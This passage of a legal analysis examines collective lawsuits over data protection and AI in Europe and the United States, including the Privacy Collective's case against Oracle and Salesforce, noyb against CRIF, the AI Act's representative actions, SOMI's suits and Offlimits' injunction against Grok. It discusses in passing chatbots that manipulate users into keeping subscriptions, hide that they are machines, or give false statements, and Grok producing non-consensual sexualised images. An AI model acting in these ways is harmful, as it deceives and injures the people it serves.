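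In *Meta Platforms Ireland* (C-319/20), the Court of Justice ruled in April 2022 that member states may let a consumer organisation sue over data protection breaches without a request from any user, and that the organisation does not have to identify a particular user whose rights were breached. The federation of German consumer organisations had sued Meta over games on Facebook that obtained users' data without properly explaining what they would do with it. The federation finally won in Germany in March 2025, over a page that Facebook had shown its users in 2012. Because it had asked for an order and not for money, the case did not settle whether an organisation can claim compensation for people who never gave it a mandate.

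### Ten million internet users against Oracle and Salesforce

Since January 2020, a Dutch statute called WAMCA has let a foundation or association claim damages for a whole group. Group members who live in the Netherlands are bound by the outcome unless they opt out. They can do so after the court appoints a representative for the group, and again if the parties settle.

Because people do not have to sign up, the law is strict about who may represent them. The court decides whether the case is admissible before it considers whether the company did anything wrong. The organisation bringing the case must be non-profit, have enough money and expertise, and keep control of the case even if an investor pays for it. The claims must be similar enough to decide together. The organisation must also be representative, and this requirement has delayed the largest Dutch privacy case for most of its six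 years.

The Privacy Collective, a foundation set up for the purpose, sued the software companies Oracle and Salesforce in August 2020. It accuses them of using cookies, small files that websites store in people's browsers, to follow ten million Dutch internet users and build advertising profiles of them. It wants €500 per user from each company, or €10 billion in total. The journalist Senay Boztas reported that Innsworth, the investor behind the Mastercard claim in Britain, fully funded the case. Oracle's general counsel called the lawsuit a "meritless action based on deliberate misrepresentations of the facts", according to ITPro's *Oracle hits back at "meritless" GDPR lawsuit*.

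The foundation tried to show that it had support by pointing to a button on its website that visitors could click to "like" the case. About 75,000 people, or 0.75 percent of the group, clicked it without leaving their contact details. In December 2021 the Amsterdam District Court ruled that the foundation was not representative and refused to let it repair the defect, as Van der Kooij and Wijnberg (2022) explain in *Claimstichting onvoldoende representatief*. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed that decision in June 2024 because a "not insignificant number" of people supported the suit.

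Oracle and Salesforce took the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which set aside the appeal ruling on 17 July 2026. Houthoff's *Supreme Court rules on jurisdiction, representativeness and similarity* (2026) explains that, under the new test, a sufficiently large proportion of the group must support the claim. People do not have to join the organisation or register for the case, and support from other organisations counts. If the known supporters are a balanced sample of the group, a court can infer that support is wider. Anonymous likes are not enough unless the court can tell that they came from people in the group.

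The court did not say what proportion is large enough. Wijn & Stael's *De Hoge Raad verduidelijkt bepaalde aspecten van ontvankelijkheid onder de WAMCA* (2026) notes that the statute contains no percentage either. Enough support is hard to show in claims over hidden tracking, because people cannot support a case about something they have never noticed. A high threshold would remove some of the advantage of an opt-out system.

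The Court of Appeal in The Hague must now decide whether the foundation is representative and whether the users' claims for financial loss are similar enough. It will judge the facts as they stand when it decides, so the foundation can still gather better evidence of support. No court has yet considered whether the tracking was legal.

A case against Amazon could prevent organisations from claiming damages under the GDPR for people who have not given them a mandate. A Rotterdam court has asked the Court of Justice whether Article 80 allows such claims. The questions, published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Case C-523/25, Stichting Data Bescherming Nederland* (2025), include whether it matters that people have two chances to opt out. The case was still pending in August 2026. The wording of Article 80 supports Amazon, since only the paragraph that requires a mandate mentions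 compensation. The EU's later Representative Actions Directive supports the other side, since it applies to GDPR breaches and lets member states choose an opt-out system.

Whether users must opt in could change the value of a claim more than any ruling on damages. If Dutch users had to opt in and one in fifty did, as in the health chatbot example, the foundation's claim against Oracle would fall from €5 billion to €100 million.

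American users sued Oracle over similar tracking in 2022, two years after the Dutch suit. Oracle denied wrongdoing but had agreed by July 2024 to pay $115 million, as Stempel reported in *Oracle reaches $115 million consumer privacy settlement*, and an appeals court upheld the settlement in February 2026. The class has about 220 million members, so the settlement amounts to roughly 50 cents per person. Dutch users have received nothing so far from their suit, which seeks about a thousand times as much per person.

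Oracle also announced in 2024 that it would close its advertising business. Christiaan Alberdingk Thijm, a lawyer for The Privacy Collective, thinks the suit may have contributed, according to Computable. That is possible, but the business had enough reason to close without the suit, because its annual revenue had already fallen from about $2 billion to $300 million in two years.

### Is this litigation on an industrial scale?

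In *From Individual Rights to Industrial Litigation* (2026), the legal scholar Mark Leiser argues that European data protection law is becoming a system for generating mass claims. He points out that regulators and courts work in parallel with little coordination, so a company can persuade a regulator that it obeyed the law and then face a group claim over the same conduct. Courts disagree about what counts as damage, so organisations can bring their cases wherever claims are easiest. AI tools make it easier to find possible breaches and draft complaints. Leiser fears that the amount of litigation will come to depend on how easy claims are to start rather than on how much harm people have suffered.

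In the German case *Brillen Rottler*, a man signed up for an optician's newsletter, asked thirteen days later for a copy of his data, and demanded €1,000 when the optician refused. The optician said the man did this systematically. The German court asked the Court of Justice whether a company may refuse a request that someone makes only to provoke a claim for damages. Concern about such requests is reasonable, because an AI agent could send thousands of them a day.

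That problem concerns individual claims, but a group claim needs a judge's approval to proceed. Leiser cites figures of 89 collective actions of all kinds filed in the Netherlands from 2020 to 2023, or about 22 a year. This makes the country one of the most active in Europe, but it is hardly an industrial scale. The sharp increases are in complaints to regulators, which rose by more than 60 percent in both Bavaria and Hamburg in 2025.

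Leiser has a better point about finality. Oracle and Salesforce have spent six years facing a €10 billion claim without learning whether the claimant may sue them. Such delay also hurts users, and clearer rules on damages and admissibility would help both sides. Leiser calls group claims an essential part of the system but suggests that courts admit them only where there is demonstrable harm. If that meant proving each person's distress before the case could start, it would exclude most claims over hidden data collection, including those that regulators have been slowest to address.

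Consumer organisations worry instead that most people with a valid claim never bring it. BEUC highlights research arguing that harms from data use and AI training are too widely spread and too hard to measure for individual suits, and that group suits need outside investors. To guard against abuse, BEUC favours the Dutch approach to settlements, in which a judge reviews whether the terms are fair and people who dislike them can still opt out.

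Dutch judges already examine who controls a claim. SOMI, a foundation that has brought privacy suits against several large technology companies, sued X in Amsterdam. In May 2026 the court demanded more information about SOMI's funding, because the investors funding the case were also paying for SOMI's other cases and the judges doubted that SOMI had enough control over this one.

Neither side of the debate is disinterested:

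| Organisation | Who pays for it |
|---|---|
| Centre for Information Policy Leadership, which published Leiser's paper | The law firm Hunton, more than 85 member companies, and consulting projects |
| BEUC | Its member organisations, EU grants and foundations |
| The Privacy Collective | Innsworth, for the Oracle and Salesforce case |
| noyb | 5,560 supporting members, donors, and sponsors including the City of Vienna and DuckDuckGo |

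The centre's member companies are potential defendants, and Innsworth profits if claims succeed. Even noyb has a sponsor with a commercial interest, DuckDuckGo, whose search engine competes with Google's.

### A credit score for almost every Austrian

Among European group claims, noyb's case against the credit reference agency CRIF has come closest to automated decision-making. According to noyb, CRIF holds the names, birth dates and addresses of almost all adults in Austria and gives them scores between 250 and 700. It has no financial information on about 90 percent of them, so it calculates their scores from their address, age and gender. Banks, phone companies and online shops use the scores to decide whom to accept as a customer. Someone with a low score might never learn that their address was the reason.

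In a letter to customers, Anca Eisner-Schwarz, the head of CRIF Austria, defended the score as highly effective at limiting the risk of unpaid bills and based on scientific principles. CRIF also argues that it has a legitimate interest in keeping the database and that informing everyone in it would be too cumbersome.

The GDPR generally prohibits fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled against SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, holding that calculating a score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. CRIF maintains that its scores are not decisive for its customers. That could differ between a bank that also checks an applicant's income and a phone shop that checks only the score, so a court might have to examine each customer separately.

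The origin of the data is a much easier question to decide for everyone at once. CRIF obtained more than seven million records from AZ Direct, a company that sells addresses for marketing. Austria's Supreme Court ruled that a credit agency may not collect data from such a source, as noyb's *Supreme Court* (2026) reported in September. The ruling came in several cases that the Viennese lawyer Robert Haupt had brought for individual clients, and it confirmed one of noyb's main allegations before noyb's own case had a first hearing. A regulator had earlier upheld a 2021 complaint by noyb but failed to end the practice because, noyb says, the companies refused to comply.

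The case also shows how claimants can examine an algorithm without a regulator's powers. Anyone can demand a copy of their own data under the GDPR, and the Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that a person affected by an automated credit check can demand an intelligible explanation of it. In *CRIF case shows*, noyb describes how it recruited 2,400 volunteers, gathered more than 28,000 of their scores, and compared them with the help of a professor of financial mathematics. This is an impressive answer to the problem of expertise, but it works because scores are personal data, and nobody can use the same right to obtain a developer's tests of whether a model would help build a weapon.

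On 9 June 2026 noyb asked an Austrian court for an injunction. Compensation requires a separate action, which Austrians must opt in to. Registration is free, but if the case succeeds, each person would pay €39 out of an expected €500 or so. CRIF would owe €3.5 billion if everyone in AZ Direct's seven million records could claim €500, but only €70 million if 2 percent register. As of September noyb had not filed the action for compensation, and it expects several courts to consider whether the claim is admissible before any of them considers what CRIF owes.

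## How consumer bodies can sue under the EU AI Act

The AI Act gives nobody a right to compensation, and its only provision on collective suits is one sentence. That sentence, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 110* page, adds the Act to the list of laws annexed to the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2020/1828* (2020), usually called the Representative Actions Directive. Qualified entities can bring representative actions against companies that break any law on the list.

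Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has been on the Representative Actions Directive's list of laws that consumer bodies can sue to enforce, according to *The Representative Actions Directive and the rise of artificial intelligence*, an article by the Irish law firm Matheson. A directive works through national laws, and Spain had still not passed its law in June 2026, more than three years after the deadline. BEUC reported that the Spanish parliament had postponed the date for amending the bill 49 times.

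### Who may sue, and what they must prove

An organisation that wants to sue in other member states must meet the criteria in Article 4 of the directive. It must have worked publicly for consumers for at least 12 months, be non-profit and solvent, and disclose its sources of funding. It also needs procedures to prevent influence by businesses and investors with a financial interest in a case. Courts abroad must then accept its place on an official list as proof that it may sue. For suits at home, each state sets its own criteria and can approve an organisation for a single case.

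According to Matheson, Ireland's three qualified entities are the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, noyb and Digital Rights Ireland. They know privacy law well, but testing an AI model for dangerous abilities requires a different skill. An institute with this skill could also apply to become a qualified entity, but it would have to make consumer protection part of its official purpose. If it sued for redress and lost, it would normally have to pay the company's legal costs.

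The organisation must show that a business broke a listed law and that the breach harms or "may harm" consumers' collective interests. What else it must prove depends on the remedy it seeks.

Injunctions are much easier to get. Under Article 8, the organisation can seek one without any consumer's permission, and without proving that anyone lost anything or that the company acted intentionally or carelessly. It therefore avoids the US federal courts' requirement to show an imminent injury. A member state may require it to consult the company first, but it can sue if the company has not stopped the violation within two weeks.

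Redress under Article 9 of the directive can mean compensation, repair, replacement, a lower price, a refund or ending the contract, but only "as available under Union or national law". The directive provides only a procedure, and neither it nor the AI Act creates a right to money, so the organisation must base its claim on another law. Consumers must also express a wish to be represented. They can do this "explicitly or tacitly", which allows for both opt-in and opt-out systems.

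A consumer body can sue without waiting for a regulator, because Article 9 allows redress claims without an earlier finding of a breach. Once it has presented the evidence it can reasonably obtain, it can ask the court under Article 18 to make the company disclose more. This helps in claims against AI developers, whose test results are rarely public, but national rules determine how much disclosure a judge will order.

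Simmons & Simmons' *AI x Dispute Resolution* (2026), a law firm's guide, predicts more suits that follow findings by the AI Office or national authorities. Article 15 of the directive lets claimants use a final decision as evidence if it comes from a court or authority "of any Member State". The AI Office's decisions fall outside that article because the office belongs to the Commission. A judge could still consider them under ordinary rules of evidence, but would not have to accept their conclusions.

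### A manipulative chatbot and a missing label

How well this route works depends on which AI safety obligation the company has breached.

| Breach | Injunction | Redress |
|---|---|---|
| A companion chatbot manipulates users into keeping their subscriptions | Available, if the organisation proves manipulation and likely significant harm | Refunds, under consumer law |
| A customer-service chatbot does not reveal that it is a machine | Easy to obtain | Usually none, because few users lose anything |
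| A frontier developer does not assess systemic risk | Uncertain | None, unless the model causes a loss |

Suppose a companion chatbot pretends to be heartbroken whenever a user tries to cancel a €15 monthly subscription, and 200,000 people each pay for ten months longer than they wanted, losing €30 million in total. Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour if this causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

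The organisation does not have to prove any user's actual loss, but it must prove every element of the prohibition, including the likelihood of significant harm. A company could argue that €150 per person is not significant. Evidence that users became isolated or stopped seeing a doctor would make a stronger case.

To get refunds, the organisation would rely on the EU's older law on unfair commercial practices, which entitles consumers to compensation, a lower price or an end to the contract. BayObLG's *Erfolglose Klage einer Verbraucherzentrale gegen Streaming-Inhalte mit neuen Werbeformaten und Qualitätseinbußen* (2026), a judgment of Bavaria's highest regional court, confirms that such claims can in principle be brought as representative actions, although the consumer centre in that case lost. A claimant who can prove deception under the older law may hardly need the AI Act to recover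 the €30 million.

Suppose an online shop's chatbot calls itself Anna and never discloses that it is a machine, which breaches Article 50 of the AI Act. Anyone can prove the breach by chatting with it, and a court would almost certainly order the shop to add a notice. But the notice costs nearly nothing and most customers lost no money, so a shop that expects only a lawsuit can wait until someone sues. A regulator would have to fine the shop to make the breach cost more than correcting it.

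Companies cannot avoid an injunction by blaming their chatbot. In May 2026 the consumer centre of the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia won a case against Aesthetify, whose chatbot had falsely attributed medical specialist titles. The company denied responsibility for what the chatbot wrote, but CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* reports that the court treated the answers as the company's own commercial practice. The centre sued under unfair competition law, which covers many false statements by chatbots whether or not the AI Act does.

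### Can a court enforce the rules for frontier models?

Suppose a frontier developer releases a model without checking whether it could help someone attack a power grid. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and mitigate such systemic risks. But Article 88 gives the Commission "exclusive powers to supervise and enforce" the chapter containing this duty, so the developer would argue that national courts have no role.

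The wording of Article 110 suggests that consumer bodies can sue over breaches of the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models, because it adds the whole Act to the list of laws covered by the Representative Actions Directive. For several other laws, the list includes only certain articles, such as Articles 5 to 7, 10 and 11 of the directive on electronic commerce. Legislators could have left out the chapter on general-purpose models in the same way. The Commission's "exclusive" power to enforce that chapter may mean only that national regulators cannot enforce it too.

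Courts have already enforced similar duties under the Digital Services Act. That law also gives the Commission "exclusive powers" over the special obligations of the largest platforms, including the duty to offer a feed not based on profiling. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital-rights group, sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram users had trouble finding this option and saving it permanently. The Amsterdam District Court ruled against Meta in October 2025. Meta appealed, but made the required changes for Dutch users in January 2026, according to DSA Observatory's *Ineffective by design* (2026). In Germany, a court in Bamberg ordered TikTok to make it easier to turn off the use of personal data for selecting videos, as heise online's *Higher Regional Court of Bamberg* reports.

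These cases are encouraging for claimants, but they are not close parallels. Deciding whether a developer has tested a model thoroughly enough for dangerous abilities takes more technical judgement than deciding whether a menu is hard to find. Legislators had good reason to assign decisions about testing to one body, because courts in 27 countries could otherwise each demand different tests. A national court is therefore more likely to intervene if the developer made no assessment than if it made a poor one. The Court of Justice will probably have to decide whether national courts can intervene even when there was no assessment.

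The organisation would also have to show that the missing assessment may harm consumers, but the AI Act defines systemic risk by its effects on matters such as public health, public security and society as a whole. If a model helps attackers cause a blackout, most of the victims will suffer as members of the public rather than as customers, and will never have used the model.

The claimant's best reply is that the directive's list includes laws on food safety, the labelling of dangerous chemicals and general product safety, which protect people from physical danger as well as from bad bargains. That argument is plausible for a model the developer sells to the public as a chatbot, weak for one that only businesses can buy, and weaker still for one the developer uses internally.

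If a court accepted both arguments, it could forbid the developer from offering the model before carrying out the assessment, because the directive's definition of a "practice" includes an omission. But the organisation would first need some evidence that the developer had not carried out the assessment. That evidence would probably have to come from a whistleblower, unless the developer's own safety report revealed the omission.

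### People who are neither consumers nor identifiable

Some people whom the AI Act is meant to protect cannot use this route. The directive covers consumers, meaning people acting outside their trade or profession, while the GDPR covers people who can be identified from the data. Nikiforov, a legal scholar, argues on the blog Transformative Private Law that AI systems create groups that fit neither law. A model may sort people into categories such as "likely defaulters" or "susceptible users". Members often do not know the category exists, and they can enter or leave it whenever the model receives new data. The AI Act refers repeatedly to risks to "groups of persons" but gives nobody the right to sue on behalf of such a group.

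Suppose a delivery company uses AI trained on anonymous statistics to score neighbourhoods, then stops offering evening shifts in low-scoring ones. The couriers who lose work are not consumers, and they may not know why the shifts disappeared. Because the system scored neighbourhoods rather than people, the company can argue that it processed no personal data.

Groups that fall outside both laws are probably uncommon. A company that uses a score to make a decision about a particular person is handling personal data, so the GDPR applies, as in noyb's case over Austrian credit scores. Nikiforov accepts this, but objects that the law then treats a harm to the group as many separate harms to individuals.

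The directive does not cover workers, students and welfare recipients, even when they can be identified. Many of the AI Act's high-risk rules will protect these people once those rules apply, so Article 110 leaves out much of what the Act regulates most strictly. For example, a rejected job applicant can rely on the GDPR, but no qualified entity can use the directive to enforce the AI Act's rules on hiring software on the applicant's behalf.

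Nikiforov proposes several repairs, each with limits:

| Proposal | Limit |
|---|---|
| Make redress opt-out, even for consumers in other countries | Article 9 requires consumers abroad to opt in, so EU legislators would have to amend it |
| Accept anonymous "likes" as proof that a group supports a case | The Dutch Supreme Court has since ruled that they are not enough unless the court can tell that they came from the group |
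| Sort claimants into categories by the type and seriousness of their harm | Somebody must still work out who belongs in each category, which is hard if the model's own categories are secret |
| Add a right to the AI Act for designated bodies to sue for "groups of persons" | He suggests it at least for injunctions, and it would not by itself create a right to compensation |
| Let trade unions and civil rights organisations sue for people who are not consumers | Each member state would have to decide this for itself |

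Suits by trade unions look the most achievable, because the directive lets states go beyond its minimum. A union can also ask its members about lost shifts, and may have agreements that entitle it to information from the employer.

Nikiforov is less convincing on compensation. He treats GDPR compensation claims brought without each person's mandate as unlawful, but the Court of Justice has not yet ruled on that question in the Dutch case against Amazon. If it allows such claims, the gap will narrow for everyone the data identifies.

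### Liability for defective software

People physically injured by an AI system will soon have stronger rights. The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were not careless. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under a 1985 directive, and lawyers have long disputed whether it covers software.

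Article 4 of the new directive settles the dispute by defining software as a product, and the preamble treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. If a company builds another developer's model into its product, that developer can be liable as the maker of a defective component. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity.

A product is defective under Article 7 if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, how the product's ability to keep learning after its release affects its safety.

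If the company released the health chatbot after 9 December, a user with organ damage would have to prove that the chatbot was defective, that she suffered harm, and that the defect caused the harm. Her chat log makes the claim plausible, so under Article 9 the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as its test records. The order must be proportionate and take trade secrets into account.

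Article 10 then makes the proof easier. The court must presume a defect in any of these situations:

- The company fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product broke a mandatory safety requirement that is meant to prevent that kind of injury.
- The product obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

Once the defect is established, the court must presume that it caused the harm if such defects typically cause that kind of harm. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the user only has to show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely. The company can rebut each of these presumptions.

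These rules greatly reduce the problem of expertise, because a judge who cannot evaluate a neural network can still recognise that a company has withheld its test records. The presumption about mandatory requirements will matter less at first, because the AI Act's high-risk rules, the most obvious source of such requirements, do not apply yet.

A manufacturer still has a defence if the scientific knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states can restrict this defence. AI developers will probably use it, because they sometimes discover what a model can do only after its release. But knowledge that becomes available while the manufacturer controls the product also counts. A developer that runs a chatbot on its own servers controls it for as long as people use it, so the developer cannot rely only on what was known at launch.

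Article 6 limits compensation to death, personal injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data, and it excludes property and data used for work. Personal injury includes medically recognised psychological harm, which could help people who become ill after long conversations with a chatbot. The directive does not compensate the million users who paid €20 for an untested feature, or people who suffer only discrimination or a breach of privacy.

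Qualified entities can bring product liability claims on behalf of groups because the Representative Actions Directive lists the 1985 Product Liability Directive, and references to that directive now apply to its successor. But for thirty seriously injured people, individual suits may work just as well, since each claim is large enough to pay for a lawyer.

Member states must put the new rules into national law by the same date, 9 December 2026. If a state is late, an injured person there cannot rely on the directive against a private company. Courts can only interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible.

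In 2022, the European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive as a companion law for claims that product liability leaves out. It would have helped people who sue over somebody's fault under national law. For example, a job applicant who suffered discrimination could have relied on it in suing the employer that used the software or the software's developer. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant proved that a company had broken a relevant duty, the court could have presumed that the breach led to the AI system's harmful output.

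The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive because it did not expect agreement on it. Someone who loses a job opportunity to a biased algorithm must therefore prove the link between the company's fault and the algorithm's decision under ordinary national rules, which differ from country to country.

### SOMI's suits against TikTok and X

Consumer organisations began using the AI Act in court before Article 110 applied. On 5 February 2025, three days after the Act's first prohibitions took effect, the Dutch foundation SOMI announced four suits in Germany against TikTok and X. German law allows redress actions for consumer claims in general, so SOMI did not have to wait for Article 110 to add the AI Act to the directive's list.

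SOMI's lawyers argued that TikTok's addictive design and its use of intimate data to select videos fall under the ban on manipulative AI, according to Spirit Legal's *Class Actions Filed Against TikTok and X in Germany* (2025). They asked for €500 to €2,000 for each of TikTok's 20 million German users and €750 to €1,000 for each of X's 11 million users. The TikTok claim would total €10 billion to €40 billion if every user took part, but that is unrealistic because German users have to register to receive anything.

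The Berlin Court of Appeal dismissed the damages action against X on 30 April 2026. Gibson Dunn's *German Court Rejects Collective Damages Claim Under GDPR* (2026) explains that the judges found the consumers' claims too different. The claims must be essentially similar because a German court first decides the questions they all share, and an administrator then pays registered consumers after checking their documents, without assessing each person's harm. The judges thought compensation depended on factors such as how sensitive the data was, how long the user had lost control of it, and whether the user felt fear. They also refused to award a uniform minimum to everyone.

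The ruling can be appealed, and there is a good argument against it. If losing control of data is damage in itself, as Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in the Facebook scraping case, a court could reasonably award everyone in the group the same basic amount. If the Berlin ruling stands, it will make group claims over manipulative chatbots very difficult in Germany, because manipulation affects each user differently. Group claims for refunds of an identical fee should be easier.

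The Berlin case concerned data protection, so it did not test the AI Act. Gibson Dunn, which advises companies on such cases, expects arguments over similarity to become a central defence in Germany and expects claimants to look for more favourable countries.

SOMI has done better in the Netherlands. In October 2025 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal let it seek compensation from TikTok for harms such as distress and loss of control over data (Tar, 2025, *TikTok ruling expands path for privacy collective claims in the Netherlands*). A year later, the Amsterdam District Court allowed SOMI's Dutch case against X to proceed after the foundation answered the judges' questions about its funding. That case covers data leaks, targeted advertising and hate speech, according to SOMI (2026). BEUC reported that SOMI also sued Snapchat in June 2026, partly over addictive design, seeking up to €1,000 for each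 of more than six million Dutch users.

X faces a group claim in Amsterdam over its handling of personal data, while a court in Berlin has dismissed a broadly similar claim. For a company estimating what a breach will cost, the country where it is sued may matter more than how serious the breach is.

### Meta's training data and Grok's images

In May 2025, the consumer centre of North Rhine-Westphalia asked a court in Cologne for an urgent order to stop Meta from training AI on public posts by Facebook and Instagram users. It relied on the GDPR and on the Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest platforms combine data from different services.

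Meta argued that the centre had no right to sue under the Digital Markets Act. According to the judgment published by Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the court disagreed in principle, although the Commission is the main enforcer of that law too. But on 23 May the court rejected the centre's request. It accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest in using the data, and found that putting posts from both services into one training set did not combine individual users' data in the way the law prohibits. Meta then went ahead with the training. Because data is hard to remove from a trained model, a later ruling against Meta would have come too late to let users choose whether their posts were used.

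Offlimits, a Dutch organisation that fights online sexual abuse, had more success against xAI and its chatbot Grok. In late December 2025, X let users edit pictures on the platform with Grok. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimates that Grok produced about three million sexualised images over the next 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. The European Commission opened an investigation on 26 January. Tech Policy Press' *Dutch court orders X, Grok to stop AI-generated sexual abuse content* reports that Offlimits thought regulators were moving too slowly. It sent the companies a demand to stop on 4 February and obtained a court order 50 days later.

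The companies told the court that they had introduced effective safeguards in January. Offlimits responded with screenshots showing that on 9 March, three days before the hearing, it had used Grok to turn a photograph of a real person into a sexualised video, and that Grok had not checked whether the person consented. Rechtbank Amsterdam (2026), the court's judgment, also points out that the companies contradicted themselves by claiming both that Grok could no longer produce images of child abuse and that nobody could technically guarantee full compliance.

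The judge did not need to understand how Grok worked, because Offlimits had raised justified doubts about the safeguards and the companies had not shown that the safeguards were effective. Many consumer organisations can test a product from the outside, and this method suits any AI system whose failures users can reproduce. It would not reveal whether a developer had assessed the risk of a cyberattack.

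On 26 March the court prohibited Grok from generating or distributing images that undress people living in the Netherlands without their explicit consent, and from producing child abuse material there. It also barred X from offering Grok on its platform while Grok violated these orders. The penalty for disobedience is €100,000 a day up to €10 million, according to Golunova (2026), in *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*. That maximum, reached after 100 days, is low for a company of xAI's size. But Offlimits (2026) argues that xAI has to disable the function worldwide, because Grok does not check where the people in pictures live.

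Offlimits won without relying on the AI Act. It used the GDPR for pictures of real people and Dutch tort law for images of invented children, which may involve no identifiable person. The court let Offlimits sue without naming the people it represented, partly because it was not asking for money. National law can therefore sometimes fill the gap that Nikiforov describes, at least for injunctions.

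In Britain, the Labour MP Jess Asato has brought an individual claim against xAI over sexualised images that users made with Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *A UK MP’s lawsuit could decide whether xAI answers*). In the EU, the AI Act's ban on systems that generate such images now applies, so a qualified entity could bring a case like Offlimits's under Article 110 in any member state with a working procedure.

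## Group suits that US courts let proceed: authors against Anthropic, job applicants against Workday

No federal statute gives Americans an equivalent of Article 110, so people who sue over AI in the United States rely mostly on older laws. In *Visible to the Court*, Yu and Hutson (2026) examined which of these disputes reach federal judges. They searched the government's database for opinions that mention artificial intelligence in the first ten pages, found 727, and kept the 559 in which AI was central, dated from 2006 to April 2026. They developed their categories by reading small batches of cases, then had OpenAI's GPT-5 sort the rest and checked a sample by hand.

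| Topic | Opinions |
|---|---|
| AI as a tool in the lawsuit itself, such as court filings written with AI | 217 |
| Intellectual property | 135 |
| Consumer protection, including misleading claims to investors | 86 |
| Data protection | 43 |
| Harmful conduct, such as negligence | 38 |
| Discrimination and bias | 22 |
| Restriction of competition | 18 |

The first row has little to do with AI safety. Of the other 342 opinions, almost 40 percent concern intellectual property and 11 percent concern harmful conduct. Even the harmful conduct opinions include one about a company's complaint that another firm had used its AI service without paying.

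Class actions are a small part of the total. Yu and Hutson counted 37 groups of claimants. Of these, 25 relied on consumer protection law, 16 on privacy law and nine on the law of negligence and similar wrongs, with some relying on more than one.

They found no litigation on safety certification, meaning how to establish that an AI system is safe enough to use. Courts do not certify products, so this is not very surprising, but it means that federal judges have had little practice with the questions that new AI statutes raise, such as how much testing is enough.

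The disputes in court also differ from the harms that people report. In the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, 261 incidents (26 percent) concern unsafe or malfunctioning systems, a category that has no clear counterpart among the court topics. Another 147 incidents concern discrimination or unequal performance, compared with 22 court opinions. Opinions on intellectual property, however, outnumber incidents in the closest database category, which contains two. A single researcher matched the two sets of categories, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the differences are large.

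The study covers only written opinions, so it misses any case that settled before a judge wrote one. It also misses every case in a state court and cases whose opinions refer only to an "algorithm". One long lawsuit can produce several opinions.

*What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) examined what followed 1,060 AI incidents. In 51 percent, those responsible made some kind of statement. Only 6 percent of the records mentioned compensation, and in 4 percent the company withdrew a product or feature. The records come mostly from news reports, so they leave out confidential settlements, and some of the incidents may not have injured anyone.

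Yu and Hutson suggest that claimants sue where existing law gives them a clear rule. People harmed by a finished AI product may therefore sue over an earlier step, such as how the company obtained its data. Near misses rarely reach court, partly because federal courts require a concrete injury.

### What a judge must find before certifying a class

Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 23 sets four conditions for every class action. The group must be too large for all its members to practically join the suit as individual plaintiffs. The members must share at least one question of law or fact. The representatives' claims must be typical of the group's, and the representatives and their lawyers must be able to protect the interests of all members.

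For most claims for money, Rule 23(b)(3) adds two more conditions. A class action must be better than the alternatives, and the shared questions must "predominate" over individual ones. To decide whether they do, a judge lists what the claimants must prove, separates the points that the same evidence can prove for everyone from those that need evidence about each member, and weighs the two groups. Some individual questions are acceptable if a court can manage them.

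In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), about 1.5 million women accused the retailer of discrimination in pay and promotion. Wal-Mart had left most of those decisions to thousands of local managers, and the Supreme Court ruled that the women had not shown a common question because nothing connected the managers' decisions. If a company replaces those managers with one algorithm, the algorithm may provide that connection.

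A class that seeks only an injunction does not have to show predominance if the company acted in a way that applies to the whole group. Under Rule 23(c)(4), a judge can also certify a single issue, such as whether a company was careless, and leave the rest to individual trials.

### Arbitration clauses and class waivers

Users of an AI product may never reach class certification, because many terms of service require arbitration, a private hearing before an arbitrator instead of a judge. These terms usually also include a class waiver, in which the user agrees to bring claims only individually. OpenAI's 2023 terms contained both and gave users 30 days to opt out.

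The Supreme Court has enforced class waivers in arbitration clauses even where they leave people with claims not worth bringing alone. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a couple sued over $30.22 in tax they were charged on a phone advertised as free. The court held that federal arbitration law overrode a California rule against class waivers in small consumer disputes. Two years later, in *American Express v. Italian Colors*, it enforced a waiver against merchants who showed that the expert evidence for their antitrust claim would cost at least several hundred thousand dollars, while none of them could recover more than $38,549.

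A class waiver could save the health chatbot's company $20 million, because each of the chatbot's million American users could demand $20 in arbitration but hardly any would.

Lawyers have found a partial answer in mass arbitration, where thousands of people file individual claims at once and the company owes a fee for each. In 2020 a judge ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate with 5,010 couriers, which meant owing about $9.5 million in fees alone. The tactic works best for claims large enough to justify the paperwork, and companies have since rewritten their terms to process such claims in batches. California's Supreme Court provided another exception in *McGill v. Citibank* (2017), ruling that a contract cannot take away a consumer's right to seek an injunction that protects the public.

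These clauses generally bind only people who accepted them, so bystanders, people whose data a company collected elsewhere, and job applicants rejected by a customer's software may be freer to sue an AI developer than its own subscribers. This helps explain why the two most important group suits against AI companies came from people who were not suing as customers.

### Seven million pirated books

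In 2021 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, began collecting books for training. A co-founder downloaded 196,640 books from Books3, a pirated collection. The company then copied at least five million files from the pirate site Library Genesis, and in 2022 at least two million from another, Pirate Library Mirror. The writers Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued the company in August 2024.

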